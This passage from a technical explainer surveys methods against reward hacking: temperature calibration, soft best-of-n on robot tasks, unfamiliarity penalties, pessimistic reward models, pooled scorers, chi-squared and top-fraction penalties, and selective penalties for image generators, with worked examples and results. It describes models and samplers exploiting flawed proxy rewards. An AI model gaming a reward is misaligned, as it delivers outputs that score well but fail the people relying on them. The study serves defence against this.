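If both causes matter, the runs can separate their contributions to the loss. The difference in true reward between fine-tuning and exact sampling, both on the proxy, measures the effect of optimizer error. The difference between exact sampling with the proxy and exact sampling with the true reward measures the effect of misspecification. In the three-image example, a generator that has collapsed onto the exploiting image has a true reward of −1. At λ = 1, this is 1.39 below exact sampling with the true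 reward, and optimizer error accounts for 1.21 of the shortfall. At λ = 2, the shortfall is 1.64, but optimizer error accounts for only 0.58. The generator's outputs are the same in both cases, so any claim about which cause is larger has to specify the temperature.

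## What reduces exploitation when the sampler is already exact?

An exact sampler draws from the optimum of an objective, and the temperature, reward, base model and penalty determine that optimum. More draws or better proposals do not change it, so reducing exploitation requires changing at least one of these four. To change it in the right direction, developers need either new information about quality or a correct assumption about where the proxy reward is wrong.

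### Choosing the temperature

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the hacking threshold, the inverse temperature λ at which true reward stops rising. Since the slope of true reward is its covariance with the proxy, the method searches for the λ at which that covariance is zero:

1. Generate outputs from the base model and obtain a proxy reward and a true reward for each.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each output by exp(λr), where r is the percentile of its proxy reward.
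3. Compute the weighted covariance of the two rewards. If it is positive, raise λ. If it is negative, lower λ.
4. Repeat until the covariance is close to zero.

The same labeled outputs can be reused for every trial value, so most of the work is obtaining the true-reward labels, which is done only once. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* tested essentially this method on its science questions, with 200 labeled examples. When the synthetic proxy was right 40% of the time or less, roughly the rate of random guessing, calibration set λ to zero, which removed the proxy's influence.

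HedgeTune relies on the labeled outputs including the exploits. In the three-image example, there is a 37% chance that 100 labeled draws contain no exploiting image. True reward then appears to rise with every increase in λ, so the search keeps raising λ, and the sampler ends up returning only the exploiting image. Even the ideal temperature raises the true reward only from 0.180 to 0.238 in this example.

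A simpler remedy is to stop always choosing the highest-scoring candidate. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested this on a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In 60 simulated tasks with safety rules, the model proposed 75 short movements at each decision. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers then put errors into the simulator's predictions and compared this rule with soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with exponential weights. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule:

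| Simulator error | Highest score | Soft best-of-n, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |

Without selection, the robot succeeded 43.8% of the time. The gains from softer selection are modest and uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, with a 90% margin of error of about three points, and the last column shows the best of four settings on those same episodes. No single setting was best for every kind of error. The method takes almost no compute to run, but someone still has to choose the setting.

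Picking the highest score succeeded 49.8% of the time with an accurate simulator, less often than soft selection did with two of the faulty simulators. The score covers only the next five control steps, so it is an imperfect proxy even when the simulator is accurate, and soft selection may be compensating for that as well as for simulator errors.

Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With noisy positions, the number of decisions that still selected an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The simulator had wrongly predicted that these movements were safe, so no rule that uses only its predictions can remove them.

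### Lowering the reward of unfamiliar outputs

Pessimistic scoring subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from the proxy reward. If a penalty lowered the exploiting image's reward from 3 to 1, that image would no longer score higher than the good one. True reward would be 0.364 at λ = 1 and would keep rising toward 0.90 as λ increased. Changing the temperature can't achieve this, but it is difficult to know which outputs to penalize.

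In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize outputs that are unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the base model. The network is less accurate on answers unlike those it trained on, so they use its squared error as the penalty. They call the method caution because reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same kind of error as a "curiosity" bonus for exploring new situations.

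They tested caution with best-of-n, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to generate up to 512 answers per question. The small network trained only on questions from GSM8K. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any number of answers, then the accuracy at 512:

| Test | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
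| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removes most of the decline. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily, but it ends 1.5 points below its peak. On the two harder tests, the proxy reward is so unreliable that the penalty works better alone than combined with it.

Some of the benefit of penalizing unfamiliar answers may come from catching unusual formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also lacked the required final line, which most ordinary answers include, so the penalty could have lowered its rank for the missing line without detecting the mistake in its reasoning.

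Caution relies on the proxy failing on unusual answers and on good answers not being unusual, so it would miss an exploit that the base model often produces and would penalize an original solution. It needs no labeled answers for training, and computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reward. But developers must choose the penalty's weight, which is hard without some true-reward labels.

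### Training a pessimistic reward model

Another way to find overrated answers is to search for them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it by repeating two steps:

1. Draw 64 answers to a prompt and take the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer, while still predicting the human comparisons in the training data.

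The second part of step 2 limits the pessimism, because lowering a high score that people's choices support makes the predictions worse. The model can still freely lower a high score that nothing in the data supports.

Xu and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. A larger language model judged how often their summaries were better than human ones:

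| Reward model | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward led to severe reward hacking, while training on the pessimistic reward did not, even though it produced a model with a KL divergence of 114 from its starting point. The pessimistic reward improved on ordinary KL-regularized training by only 0.6 points, so in this test it was more a substitute for the KL penalty than an improvement on it. Using both was worse than using either alone. The advantage was larger in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the researchers knew the true reward. The new method scored 98.3 on that task, compared with 91.8 for KL-regularized PPO.

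The pessimistic reward also improved best-of-64, from 32.0% to 39.2%. This is weak evidence that it reduced reward hacking, because best-of-n with the ordinary reward was still improving at 128 draws.

The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the reward network can represent the true reward and that the human comparisons cover good answers. The method requires an extra round of training with 64 generated answers per prompt. An exploit that the base model produces once in a million draws would rarely appear among those 64, so the reward model would have to learn from other examples to lower its score.

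### Adjusting the base model and pooling several scores

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* also changes the base model's part of the tilted distribution, by raising its probabilities to a power a. With b as the weight on the reward, the target becomes

p(x)^a × exp(b r(x)) / (normalizing constant)

This is the same as adding (a − 1) ln p(x) to the weighted reward b r(x), so samplers for the ordinary tilt still work if they can obtain the base model's log probabilities. An exponent above 1 favors outputs that are likely under the base model. That helps if exploits are rarer than good outputs, but it also makes rare good outputs less common. For the three images at b = 1, raising a from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of the exploiting image from 13.2% to 0.3%, and that of the good image from 34% to 13%. The true reward falls to 0.130, below the base model's. With the best choice of b, an exponent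 of 2 gives a true reward of 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.238 from adjusting the temperature alone.

The larger change is to combine several scores, each with its own weight. The scores can come from reward models or from the log probabilities that other language models assign to an answer. This combination is called a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP). To set the weights, the method generates answers to a few hundred questions, checks which are correct, and adjusts the weights to increase the average true reward. A weight can become negative, so a score that is usually wrong still provides useful evidence.

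Pooling works best when the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each scorer's log-odds for the right one are normally distributed across questions with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A single scorer then gives the right answer the higher probability on 84% of questions. Adding the log-odds of four such scorers raises this to 97.7% if they are independent, but only to 89.7% if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more scorers can't raise it above 92.1%.

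The paper tested pooling with four small language models on GSM8K, using 200 labeled questions. When Gemma-3-1B generated the candidates, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 60.1%, compared with 59.4% for the most successful version of best-of-n. When the strongest of the four models generated them, SLOP reached 83.9% and best-of-n 84.5%. The method needs labels, and every model in the pool must score every candidate.

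Khattar and colleagues tried the same kind of calibration on their robot tasks, fitting new weights for safety and progress. In one group of tasks near simulated people, with an arm that responded too strongly, the new weights raised the number of successful episodes under soft best-of-n from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across the 57 tasks they had not used for fitting, the success rate with the same arm error hardly changed, from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the arm responded too weakly, the new weights reduced both safety and success. Weights that correct errors in a few labeled cases may not work in other cases.

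### Replacing the exponential

The exponential in the tilted distribution comes from the KL penalty, and a different penalty gives a different function. Let w(x) = q(x)/p(x) be the ratio of the new model's probability to the base model's. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (w − 1)² under the base model. This equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage coefficient. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits C, which determines how far errors on rare outputs can spread.

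With a penalty weight β, the objective is

E_p[w r − (β/2)(w − 1)²]

where w can't be negative and must average 1 under the base model. A Lagrange multiplier μ enforces the second condition. Setting the derivative for each output to zero gives r − β(w − 1) − μ = 0. Writing c for μ − β and solving for w gives w = (r − c)/β. An output with a reward below c would have a negative ratio, so its probability is zero instead. The optimum is

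q(x) = p(x) × max(0, (r(x) − c)/β)

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. One more point of reward now adds 1/β to an output's probability ratio, whereas in the KL tilt it multiplies the ratio by exp(1/α).

With β ≈ 0.448, the chi-squared optimum for the three images has the same average proxy reward as the KL tilt at λ = 1. But it produces the exploiting image 7.2% of the time instead of 13.2%, and its true reward is 0.449 instead of 0.208. The drawback is that it also produces rare, excellent outputs less often. If the third image had been excellent, the chi-squared optimum would have produced it about half as often as the KL tilt.

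Slower growth also makes exact sampling cheaper. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no probability ratio exceeds 1 + 1/β, so rejection sampling at β = 0.1 needs at most 11 draws on average. The corresponding limit for a KL penalty at α = 0.1 is about 22,000, although equal weights do not mean equally strong optimization. InferenceTimePessimism, the sampler that Huang and colleagues built on this result, works as follows:

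1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the c for which the ratios max(0, (r − c)/β) average 1 over these answers.
3. Draw new answers one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest possible ratio, and return the first accepted answer.
4. If N answers go by without an acceptance, return one more draw from the base model.

With the right β, the loss in true reward provably matches the lowest loss any algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant factor. This loss is proportional to the square root of the proxy's mean squared error, while the worst-case loss of best-of-n is roughly proportional to the cube root. For a mean squared error of one in a million, the losses are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee does not weaken as n grows. However, the right β depends on the proxy's error and on how well the base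 model covers good answers, and developers usually don't know either.

The experiments show a smaller advantage. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and the smallest of four reward models, choosing the best of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, whereas InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did slightly better. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the study tuned β for InferenceTimePessimism but not n for best-of-n. Yu and colleagues, including Block, who also co-wrote the InferenceTimePessimism paper, call the method too conservative in practice because it restrains all unlikely answers, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them.

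*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes another penalty, which applies only to the part of a probability ratio above a limit M. The optimum is the base model restricted to the top 1/M of its outputs by proxy reward. A sampler can approximate it by drawing N answers and picking one uniformly from the best N/M. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so an exploit gains nothing from an extreme score.

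Here is the best that each penalty can do for the three images if a developer tunes its strength perfectly:

| Penalty | Best setting | Good images | Exploiting images | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | λ ≈ 0.68 | 30.0% | 6.1% | 0.238 |
| Chi-squared | β = 0.22 | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0.727 |
| Top fraction | Top 20% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.900 |

All three fail if the developer optimizes too strongly for reward. The chi-squared optimum produces only the exploiting image once β falls to 0.02, and the top-fraction rule does the same once it keeps only the top 1%. The ranking in the table is also specific to this example.

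The best penalty depends on how quality is defined. Huang and colleagues measure the average true reward and assume that the proxy's squared error is small. Sriraman and Block measure how often an answer beats one from the base model, and assume that the proxy and the true reward rarely rank two ordinary answers differently. Under Sriraman and Block's definition, ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can do far worse than the top-fraction rule. The top-fraction rule's remaining advantage over best-of-n is that extra draws can't cause over-optimization.

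### Penalizing only suspicious images

A KL penalty on every output also discourages changes that the proxy correctly rewards. In GARDO, He and colleagues apply the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose proxy rewards look least trustworthy. These are the images that rank much higher in their batch under the proxy than they do on average under two other reward models.

In an idealized case, the penalty has a weight of 1 and applies only to the exploiting image. Replacing ordinary images with good ones then carries no penalty, so the optimum produces the good image 97.3% of the time and the exploiting one 2.7% of the time. The optimum also keeps only the highest-reward trusted images, so variety disappears. GARDO counters this by giving more weight to high-scoring images that differ from the others in their group.

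GARDO also replaces the base model in the penalty with the current model from time to time. By itself, this makes exploitation worse. If each round reached its exact tilt, two rounds at α = 1 would multiply the base distribution by exp(r) twice, which is the same as one round at α = 0.5. For the three images, that raises the exploiting image's share from 13% to 65%. Any protection therefore has to come from the selective penalty.

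He and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, on two separate tasks: rendering text and following prompts about the number, color and position of objects. HPSv3, a preference model that had no role in training, gives an independent measure of quality:

| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | Object score | HPSv3 after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
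| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

On text, GARDO gets the full gain in the target without lowering HPSv3. On objects, it avoids most of the loss, but its images still score below the base model's. Continuing the text training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised text accuracy to 0.96 and lowered HPSv3 to 9.51, so some over-optimization may remain.

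The method assumes that the other reward models do not share the proxy's flaws. If they all gave the noisy storefronts high scores, the method would not penalize those images. He and colleagues consider the need for suitable extra reward models the method's main limitation, especially for video.

### Penalties on the whole distribution

In October 2026, Passaro and colleagues proposed penalties on finished images that change the target by adding to each image's reward. One version gives an image more reward the further it is from the model's other images, which discourages collapse, and the closer it is to images from the base model, which discourages drift. Another rewards only variety.

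The comparison used the same image generator and the same two tasks, with models matched at the same target score. At an object score of 0.96, a standard measure of distance from the base model's images fell from 120 to 111–114, and a measure of variety rose from 0.174 to 0.193–0.225. The extra reward made each training step 3–9% longer.

These results show less drift and more variety, but they don't establish that exploitation fell. The images scored about the same as before on two preference models, so there is no direct evidence that true reward improved. A reward for variety alone can encourage an exploit, because it favors rare images. If the three images are completely unlike one another, adding the variety reward with a weight of 1 to the tilt at α = 1 raises the exploiting image's share from 13.2% to 16.6%. Staying close to the base model's images can offset this, but only if the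 chosen distance measure separates exploiting images from ordinary ones. It also preserves the base model's biases.
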